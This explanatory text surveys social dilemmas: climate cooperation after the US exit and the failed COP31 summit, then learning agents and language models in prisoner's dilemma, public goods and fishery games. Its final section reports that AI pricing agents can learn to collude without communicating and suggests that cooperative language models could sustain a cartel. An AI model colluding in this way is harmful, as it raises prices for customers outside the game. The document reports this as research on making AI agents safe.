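The 2016 result is evidence against two simple predictions. Other countries did not make up for the expected loss of American effort, and they did not abandon their own policies, as players using permanent retaliation would have. The result is compatible with domestic conflict and with the version of free riding in which a government does the same whatever others do. The 2020 rise is harder to interpret because the pandemic was under way and countries were due to update their Paris pledges at about the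 same time. Melnick's results held after some adjustments for such influences, but no adjustment can fully separate those influences from the effect of a single election. The laws also varied in importance, and some concerned adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions.

Melnick found the same tendency over a longer period. When other countries' environmental policies became stricter by an average of one point on a six-point scale, a country's own policy became stricter by about 0.9 points the following year, after allowing for its own long-term trend. Melnick suggests that governments learn from each other. A country that invests heavily in clean energy shows others that it expects the investment to be profitable, and this can outweigh their temptation to leave the work to that country. But a shared cause, such as a fall in the price of solar panels, would also make policies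 move together. Melnick treats the correlations as a check on the usual assumption and does not claim that one country's policy caused another's.

In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) found that countries set stronger targets for the 2021 Glasgow summit if their closest political partners had set strong ones under the Paris Agreement. This pattern fits conditional cooperation better than either side's simplest account. It could also arise because countries learn from their partners, or because partners resemble each other in ways that affect their climate policies.

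*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a more favorable estimate of American influence: other countries pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tons of cuts for every ton the United States pledged. The ratio does not show that American pledges caused the others, because the rest of the world emits far more than the United States and would probably have pledged larger total cuts even without American influence.

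The United States has now left the agreement a second time. Perry World House's *Climate Cooperation in Transition* (2025) describes the result as a vacuum of leadership, finance and ambition, and Morgan (2026), in *Anchoring Climate Cooperation in an Evolving International Order*, writes that governments have given climate change a lower priority. But most countries are still taking part. According to the UN climate body's *Draft text* (UNFCCC, 2026), 163 parties had submitted their latest round of pledges by 9 November 2026. This count doesn't show whether the pledges are weaker than they would have been had the United States stayed.

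### The summit in Antalya

COP31, the annual UN climate summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, blamed "unbridgeable red lines".

Accounts differ over whose fault this was. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite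 its weakness on finance and on the harm done by measures such as Europe's border charge. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, pointed out that every country had agreed to transition away from fossil fuels at the Dubai summit three years earlier (Xinhua, *UN chief voices disappointment at COP31 outcome*, 2026).

None of this looks much like a prisoner's dilemma. The EU was not trying to avoid cutting its own emissions when it rejected the pact, which would not have forced any country to cut. The dispute over wording was closer to chicken, with each side holding out for its own terms, except that countries that sell fossil fuels may have preferred no agreement to one that named fossil fuels. Free riding better explains the dispute over money, because each rich country would like the others to pay.

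The summit did adopt decisions on adapting to climate change and on helping workers and communities through the transition. Outside the formal talks, Carbon Brief reports, about 80 countries backed a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, a statement on 3 December, the head of the UN climate body puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges, compared with well over 4°C without UN cooperation (Stiell, 2026). That comparison probably overstates the UN's effect, because clean energy has also become much cheaper since the Paris Agreement.

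### Cheaper clean energy

According to Wagner, solar panels have become about 90 per cent cheaper over the past ten years, onshore wind power about 70 per cent cheaper and batteries more than 90 per cent cheaper. Stiell reports that more than 90 per cent of new renewable power projects produce electricity more cheaply than their fossil-fuel equivalents.

Costs like these can end a dilemma. If the cost of cutting emissions in the original ten-country example falls from 10 to below 3, cutting becomes the dominant choice, as lighting the window was for the two shopkeepers. No treaty or penalty is then necessary, because each country does better by cutting whatever the others do.

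The fall in costs also came partly from countries' own purchases, because manufacturers improve as they produce more. Suppose the cost of a cut starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each other country that makes one. A country acting alone still loses 7, but if eight others have acted, its cost is 2 and it gains by joining them. This is an assurance game, in which a large enough group of early buyers can make it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. The early buyers still face a free-rider problem, since they pay high prices for the technology while their purchases make it cheaper for latecomers.

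The game has changed more in some countries and sectors than in others, most clearly for new power stations and cars in countries that import their fuel. Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, said that three-quarters of humanity live in such countries. He also said that solar power met nearly three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, and that almost one in three new cars sold in 2026 would be electric. A fuel-importing country that builds solar farms saves money and becomes less exposed to oil shocks, whatever other countries do.

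Existing power stations are a harder case. Suppose electricity from a new solar farm costs 4 cents a unit, from a new coal plant 7 cents, and from an old coal plant, whose construction is already paid for, 3 cents. A selfish government will build solar farms to meet new demand but keep the old coal plant running. This helps explain why emissions reached a record high in 2025 while clean energy was growing quickly. Solar and wind farms also need most of their money at the start, so their cost advantage is smaller in poor countries where borrowing is expensive.

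Cleaner methods of making steel, cement and chemicals often still cost more, so carbon leakage remains a danger and the free-rider argument is most convincing in these industries. Cheap clean energy threatens the income of countries that export oil and gas, which makes cooperation less attractive to them. They have more reason to obstruct the transition as it speeds up.

Cheaper solar panels also do little to pay for sea walls or drought-resistant farming. Wagner reports that rich countries gave developing ones only about $30 billion in public money for adaptation in 2024. The summit in Antalya ended without a decision on a proposed target of $120 billion. A rich country that wants poorer ones protected benefits when another donor pays, so donors are still in much the same position as the ten neighbours with their shared project.

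## Social dilemmas among learning agents

Governments and donors can think about what others will do, but players that don't can end up in the same trap. Researchers study how this happens using *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer program called an *agent* tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Some researchers hope such agents will help explain how people come to cooperate. Others are preparing for AI systems with different owners, such as self-driving cars, that will have to deal with one another.

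### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) over and over, but remember nothing about earlier rounds. One cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. The first agent's expected reward is

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p*(1 + *q*).

As this agent cooperates more often, its expected reward changes at the rate −(1 + *q*). This rate is negative for every value of *q*, so an agent that adjusts its policy to increase its reward cooperates less and less. The other agent does the same, and both end up with a reward of 1. If both start by cooperating half the time, learning lowers their average reward from 2.25 to 1.

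If the two agents always had the same probability *p* of cooperating, both would gain by raising it, because each one's reward would rise at the rate 3 − 2*p*. Independent learners miss this gain because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed.

Memory makes cooperation possible, as in any repeated game, but independent learners seldom learn to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) let agents react to the previous round and trained pairs of them on payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Independent learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the −2 that constant mutual defection gives. This is probably because each agent starts out acting more or less at random, which gives its partner nothing to gain by cooperating, so both learn to defect before either can learn to reciprocate.

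Larger populations can also end up in mutual defection. In Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, 32 agents played against their neighbours in a network and saw only an opponent's last move. Most randomly wired networks ended in complete mutual defection unless they had few links. Agents cooperated more when they could choose their partners. But when they saw each partner's identity as well as its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions, because defectors could pick out the unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents saw an opponent's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose back above 50 per cent.

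### Dilemmas played out over time

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single move. People who share a fishery cooperate through a long series of actions, and they have to learn how to carry them out. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a *sequential social dilemma*, a game played over many steps in a changing environment, in which cooperating and defecting are whole patterns of behaviour. They test whether a game is one in four steps:

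1. Train agents under different conditions and measure a relevant behaviour, such as how often they attack.
2. Count policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above a higher one as defecting. Those in between count as neither.
3. Let policies of both kinds play each other in every combination. The average total rewards are estimates of T, R, P and S.
4. Check whether the estimates satisfy Macy and Flache's inequalities.

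In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but a successful attacker has all the apples to itself until its rival returns. Agents learned to attack more when apples grew back slowly and when a rival stayed out for longer. They seldom attacked when apples were plentiful, since one agent couldn't collect them all. Most of the versions that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas.

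In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are nearby. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger and when a partner could share in it from further away. Depending on these settings, the estimated payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or an assurance game.

The four payoffs in a matrix game don't show how hard it is to learn to cooperate or defect. Giving agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Attacking a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A high discount factor helps players cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in both of these games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more. In Gathering this was probably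 because an attack brings a reward only later, when the attacker collects apples undisturbed.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the definition to larger groups by replacing the table with Schelling's two lines. The two five-agent games they used have since become standard tests.

- **Cleanup** is about providing a public good. Agents eat apples worth 1 each, but waste builds up in a river some distance away. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, and once waste covers 40 per cent of it none grow at all. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent that is cleaning can't be eating.
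- **Harvest** is about restraint in using a common-pool resource. An apple is more likely to grow back when there are others nearby. With three or more close by, the chance is 5 per cent at each step; with one, it is 0.5 per cent; with none, it is zero. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the game.

In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. To confirm that the games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by removing their ability to clean, and compared the rewards. Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games.

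### Changing the rewards

One remedy is to make agents care about how others are doing. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour. If *r*ᵢ is an agent's own payoff and there are *N* players, the agent learns from

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − [α/(*N* − 1)] Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − [β/(*N* − 1)] Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players. The weight α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, which is roughly envy, and β measures how much it dislikes being ahead, which is roughly guilt. Since agents in these games earn rewards at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

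In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than groups of ordinary learners, with two agents regularly cleaning the river while the others ate. Envy made no such difference there, because fining an agent that isn't cleaning doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others when they took too many. This was wasteful, since the fines greatly reduced the group's earnings, as punishment often does in experiments with people.

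Timing explains much of the effect. The damage from overharvesting appears late, but the overharvester gets ahead of the others at once, so guilt and envy give agents an early signal of the harm. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this signal, the benefit disappeared. The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and they improved cooperation only when they made up most of the group.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality, and based both on future rather than past rewards. Their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared the rewards more equally.

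All these agents have to see one another's rewards, which competitors would have no reason to reveal. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward, watch what happens to the others, and estimate what it would have earned in their place. In the game Escape Room, at least three of five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever before the others can leave through a door and earn 10. Selfish learners never pull it and earn nothing. The best of the new agents reached the maximum group total of 17, although the same agents took the penalty every time.

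The results for Cleanup show that a high group total can hide inequality. The most productive group, whose agents saw one another's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group of inequity-averse agents that only estimated rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Although these agents estimated rewards, each still saw everything the others observed and did during training. When agents could see only part of the map, cooperation among the inequity-averse ones collapsed. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards still collected the most.

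### Shaping how the other agent learns

The second remedy leaves the rewards alone. An agent that uses *opponent shaping* takes into account that its partner is also learning, and that its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. Foerster and colleagues called their version LOLA. In the game without memory, an ordinary learner changes *p* in proportion to ∂*V*₁/∂*p*, the effect on its own expected reward *V*₁. LOLA adds a second term:

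∂*V*₁/∂*p* + η × (∂*V*₁/∂*q*) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*p*∂*q*).

Here η is the size of the partner's learning step and *V*₂ is the partner's expected reward. The first bracket is what the agent gains if the partner cooperates more. The second is how the agent's own cooperation changes the partner's incentive to cooperate.

With the standard payoffs and no memory, the extra term makes a shaping agent learn to defect even faster than an ordinary one. The agent gains 4 − *p* for each unit increase in *q*. The partner's incentive to cooperate is −(1 + *p*), which falls as the agent cooperates more because greed is larger than fear. The second bracket is therefore −1, and the extra term is −η(4 − *p*).

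Shaping needs repeated play in which agents remember earlier rounds. An agent can then learn to copy its partner's last move. If it does so reliably enough, a partner that learns only from its own rewards will tend towards cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit for tat and averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 that full cooperation gives. They also paired LOLA agents with ordinary learners. The table shows the first agent's average reward.

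| | Partner is an ordinary learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is an ordinary learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **First agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns a higher reward by using LOLA, whichever method its partner uses, and both agents do best if both use it. The choice of learning method is therefore not a social dilemma here.

A drawback of LOLA is that, in its original form, each agent needs direct access to its partner's policy. Foerster and colleagues also tested it in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. When the agents had access to each other's policies, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to infer the policies from behaviour, this fell to about 60 per cent, not far above what indiscriminate collecting would give. *COLA* (2022) identifies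 another flaw. Each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

Recent methods need much less information. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that could use the whole history of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without knowing which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. They defected when they trained only against other learners or knew from the start which kind they faced.

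Weis and colleagues traced this result to extortion of the kind Press and Dyson described. Playing against many strategies teaches an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. This adaptability leaves it open to extortion, and a new agent trained against an adaptable one learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate, until both did. Extorters had also helped cooperation begin in Hilbe's simulations.

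Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and had a computer discover the learning rule. The rule uses only the moves an agent has seen, its own rewards and payoff table. In a tournament of five games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, it came first on average against methods that could inspect their opponents' policies. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language models.

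### Solving the dilemma or removing it

An agent that cooperates after a researcher changes its reward may no longer be facing a dilemma. Binmore's two questions about Adam can test for this, as long as they are asked about the rewards the agent learns from. The table applies several methods to the standard payoffs.

| What each agent learns from | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
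| **Its own payoff** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **The average of both payoffs** | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | Cooperating is dominant |
| **Inequity aversion, α = 1 and β = 0.6** | 2 | 3 | 1 | −5 | Assurance game |
| **Inequity aversion, α = 5 and β = 0.05** | 4.75 | 3 | 1 | −25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **T and S swapped** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Cooperating is dominant |

Hughes and colleagues chose not to train agents on the group's total reward because doing so "assumes away" the problem they wanted to study. A milder form of this objection applies to their method. Guilt removes greed once β is above 0.4, but fear remains, and envy makes it worse. In the third row, an agent should cooperate only if it believes the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 6/7.

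The fourth row uses the weights that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma under these weights, so the success of those agents must have come from features that are not in the table, such as fines and the timing of rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, 2026) tried the same weights in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents did not learn to cooperate.

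The last row is Altmann and colleagues' own method. Agents tell each other what they have earned, and the method adjusts their rewards by transferring what a defector gained through exploitation to its victim. Agents kept cooperating even when the size of all the rewards changed during training, a change that made several rival methods fail. The method works by removing both greed and fear, and it relies on truthful reports.

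Removing the dilemma works for a company that owns both agents, since it wants the highest total payoff. But if two companies own one agent each and earn the original payoffs, they face a prisoner's dilemma themselves when they choose how to train their agents. If one company trains its agent on the average of both payoffs, that agent always cooperates, and the other company earns 5 instead of 3 by keeping its own agent selfish. If the other company's agent is selfish, the first company earns 0 instead of 1 by training its agent on the average.

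*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that values each action partly by what it would be worth in its partner's position. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a version that always acted on this concern was exploited by an ordinary selfish learner, earning 0.7 a round to the learner's 3.7. A second version switched to harming its partner for a while whenever the partner seemed to be defecting. The selfish learner then learned to cooperate, and the two together earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6. Like tit for tat, the second version induced cooperation by retaliating against defection, without changing the selfish learner's rewards.

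The method has worked only with two players so far, and it worked less clearly in a small version of Cleanup. In that game, the pair earned an average of 14 when both were selfish learners, 16 when one was the switching agent and 18 when one was the unconditional cooperator, but results varied too much between runs to rank the three pairings with confidence.

Shaping usually passes the test, because each agent still learns from its own payoff. Lee and colleagues' rule is a partial exception. For 40 per cent of its initial training, it played against copies of itself, and the researchers gave both sides the average of their rewards. Those games were not dilemmas, as the second row of the table shows. The finished rule receives only its own rewards, but part of its tendency to cooperate may come from training with shared ones.

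### A simulated climate negotiation

Researchers have also put learning agents in charge of regions of the world in RICE-N, a simulator they released in 2022 for a competition to design climate agreements. It builds on Nordhaus's regional model of the climate and the economy. Each agent decides how much to invest, how far to cut emissions and what tariffs to charge. Researchers can use the simulator to test negotiating rules that are too complicated for the ten-country example. In the basic procedure, pairs of regions propose emissions cuts to each other and accept or reject the offers.

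In RICE-N, however, regions cannot cut emissions by less than the minimum they have agreed to. If negotiation leads to less warming in the simulator, that shows what self-interested regions might agree to when pledges are binding, but not whether they would keep pledges that nobody enforces, which is the main difficulty in Barrett's models. Each region is also a single agent with a single goal, so the simulator leaves out the domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger consider decisive.

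Opponent shaping could in principle enforce cooperation, since a shaping agent makes its own cooperation depend on what others do. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version that works with more than two agents. Each agent favours actions that benefit the others if it has been doing better than expected, and actions that harm them if it has been doing worse. It rewards and punishes much like tit for tat, but in response to its own results rather than a particular partner's last move. In a large group, it may therefore punish everyone for what one member did.

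## Language models as players

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. When one plays a social dilemma, a researcher describes the rules, the payoffs and any earlier rounds in a written *prompt*, and the model replies with a choice. By contrast, the agents in Cleanup and Harvest start untrained and learn to play from rewards.

A language model's choices in these games are hard to interpret. A learning agent's goal is its reward, but a language model pursues the points described in a prompt only as far as its training or the prompt leads it to. Its training text also includes a large literature on these games, so it may repeat what that literature recommends instead of working out which choice earns the most points. In a transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a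 model deciding how much of $100 to put in a shared pot begins by naming the public goods game.

### Ten rounds with one partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Their opponents included one another and some simple programs. One program defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. Against this program, OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine, earning 90 points. It would have earned 72 if it had cooperated throughout.

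GPT-4's scores support Akata and colleagues' description of it as "unforgiving" but not as "selfish". Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 earned 80 points, so it must have cooperated in every round and passed up the 2 extra points it could have earned each time by defecting. Its behavior looks more like permanent retaliation against defectors than selfishness. It did forgive a defection when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

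### A lake shared by five

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether models can manage a common-pool resource. Five copies of a model share a lake, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how many units to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-unit limit. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 units. The agents can talk between rounds, and the game lasts at most twelve months.

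If each agent takes 10 units a month from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 each time, and the group catches 600 over the year. If each tries to take 11 a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month and the group has caught only 195.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that few of the original models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models survived more often. A model that depletes the resource may therefore have miscalculated, much as some people in public goods games misunderstand the effects of contributing.

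In a later version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write rules for the fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. In some settings, there are too few fish to keep all five agents alive. The agents readily draft rules that would save the group by removing a member, but almost never pass them. Ostrom's principle that users should be able to change the rules doesn't help much when every useful change would sacrifice one of them.

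### Models trained to reason

*Reasoning models* work through a problem in writing before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared them with ordinary models in a four-player public goods game. Each player gave everything or nothing, and the researchers doubled the total. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single-round trials.

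| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| **DeepSeek** | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same, with extended thinking: 93 |

In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, as free riders do.

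GPT-4o also contributed less when it had to reason in steps, and its contribution rate fell to 33 per cent with fifteen steps. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as more time to reason.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where groups of seven copies of a model played for fifteen rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round and could join either a group whose members rewarded and punished one another or a group without sanctions. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4, o1-preview 9.2, and three settings of o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. The ordinary models enforced cooperation mostly through rewards, whereas people in the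 experiment this one copied punished more often than they rewarded.

### Does the pattern hold in 2026?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models had largely disappeared among newer ones. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points. Under those instructions, the standard answer in a dilemma played once is to defect, and the five newer models nearly always did, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

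The models cooperated much more when the rules rewarded cooperation. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation, they averaged 0.07 in the single games. The average rose to 0.59 when the same players had an 80 per cent chance of another round, and to 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments. It reached only 0.32 when partners changed every round and each model saw its new partner's record.

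Models that are not told to be selfish differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. The rate fell across successive small OpenAI models and rose across successive Google ones.

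Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds but never in the last round, as the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts. Claude Opus 4.6, however, still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds.

Affonso's averages are not strictly comparable, because the nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs, while the others also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected, so its average depends heavily on which opponents it played. GPT-5 Nano defected against almost every opponent.

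*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a cooperative choice need not show concern for others. The researchers gave five models Milinski's climate game, in which six players have a shared target of 120, and included a version in which missing the target carried no risk. In that version, a contribution costs the player and helps nobody. The table shows the average contribution per player in the no-risk version.

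| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, told that only its own cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target, or much more, even when there was no risk of the disaster. The size of the risk also made little difference to contributions. When asked separately, three models usually identified which plan would earn more at low and high risk, but they contributed nearly the same amount at both.

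Fixed habits can also cause a group to fail when one member is replaced. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but with one Qwen3-235B agent in place of a Gemini agent, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

The 2025 finding that reasoning makes models selfish doesn't describe the newer models well. Their behavior depends more on who trained them, what goal the prompt states and whether the game repeats than on whether they reason. They are also poor substitutes for human participants. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that only one of eleven models gave less to a public good over time, as people usually do, and seven gave more at the end than at the start.

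### Wording, disguises and realistic tasks

Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the choices, used dollars or coins instead of points, and added cover stories, but GPT-4 still seldom forgave a defection. However, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites studies in which changing the story around a game changed a model's strategy even though the payoffs stayed the same, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites one in which wording mattered as much as the choice of model. A cooperation rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's general behaviour.

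Changing the labels also does little to hide the game. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, but the sample prompt uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which any reader of the literature would recognise. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training text.

A more demanding test changes the rules so that the familiar answer is wrong. Huynh and colleagues did this by setting the risk to zero, and most models still gave the familiar answer. Recall could explain this, but so could a general tendency to divide costs equally.

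Researchers do not yet know whether a model's play in a payoff table predicts how it will negotiate a contract or manage a budget, and Affonso names this as a question for further research. The link is weak even between simple games, since the models that cooperated most in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas did not demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

### Programs written by language models

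A language model can also write the program that plays the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for Cleanup and for Gathering, the apple game with the beam. Each program controlled every agent in the game. The model received the agents' results and revised its program three times. In Cleanup, ten agents running Gemini's programs earned a combined 2.75 points a step when Gemini received measures such as equality along with the average reward, and 1.79 when it received only the average reward. A simple reinforcement learner lost 0.16 points a step.

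*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) adds a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrites the first model's instructions and tools. When Opus's goal was the highest total for the group, the programs made some agents clean permanently. With Gemini writing the programs, the group earned 3.20 a step, but the worst-off agent lost 211 points over the game. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, Gemini's agents took turns cleaning. The group still earned 3.16 a step, and the worst-off agent gained 290 points.

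Gallego notes that this cooperation is a joint optimum and not an equilibrium among self-interested players. A joint optimum comes from the program that gives the best result if all the agents run it. In an equilibrium, no owner would gain by changing only their own agent's program.

For example, the owner of one Cleanup agent could make it skip its turn at the river. The other nine would still do most of the cleaning, and that agent would have more time to eat apples. The owner would probably gain unless the other programs retaliated. Gallego's results therefore don't show that ten companies with one agent each would keep to the same rota.

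### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation may be bad for people outside the game, even when it is an equilibrium. Suppose two sellers each pay $4 per item and can charge $10 or $8. Ten customers each buy one item from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. The table shows the sellers' profits in dollars.

| | Second seller charges $10 | Second seller charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
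| **First seller charges $10** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **First seller charges $8** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. If both sellers cooperate, together they earn $20 more than if both defect, and their customers pay $20 more. In a real market some customers would also stop buying, so the customers would lose more than the sellers gained. If the sellers meet repeatedly, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain the high price when δ is at least 1/2.

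Pricing programs can learn to collude without being programmed to. Affonso cites an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement learners that set prices came to collude without communicating. They answered a price cut with a period of lower prices, then gradually raised them again. These programs were not language models, but a language model that reciprocates could support a high price in the same way. The binding payments that worked so well for Tewolde and colleagues' models would be just as useful to a cartel.

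Training a model to cooperate with whoever it meets could therefore make this problem worse. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) instead subtract penalties from a model's reward when the model is easy to exploit, colludes with a partner or harms outsiders. Someone still has to decide which outsiders to count and how to measure the harm to them.
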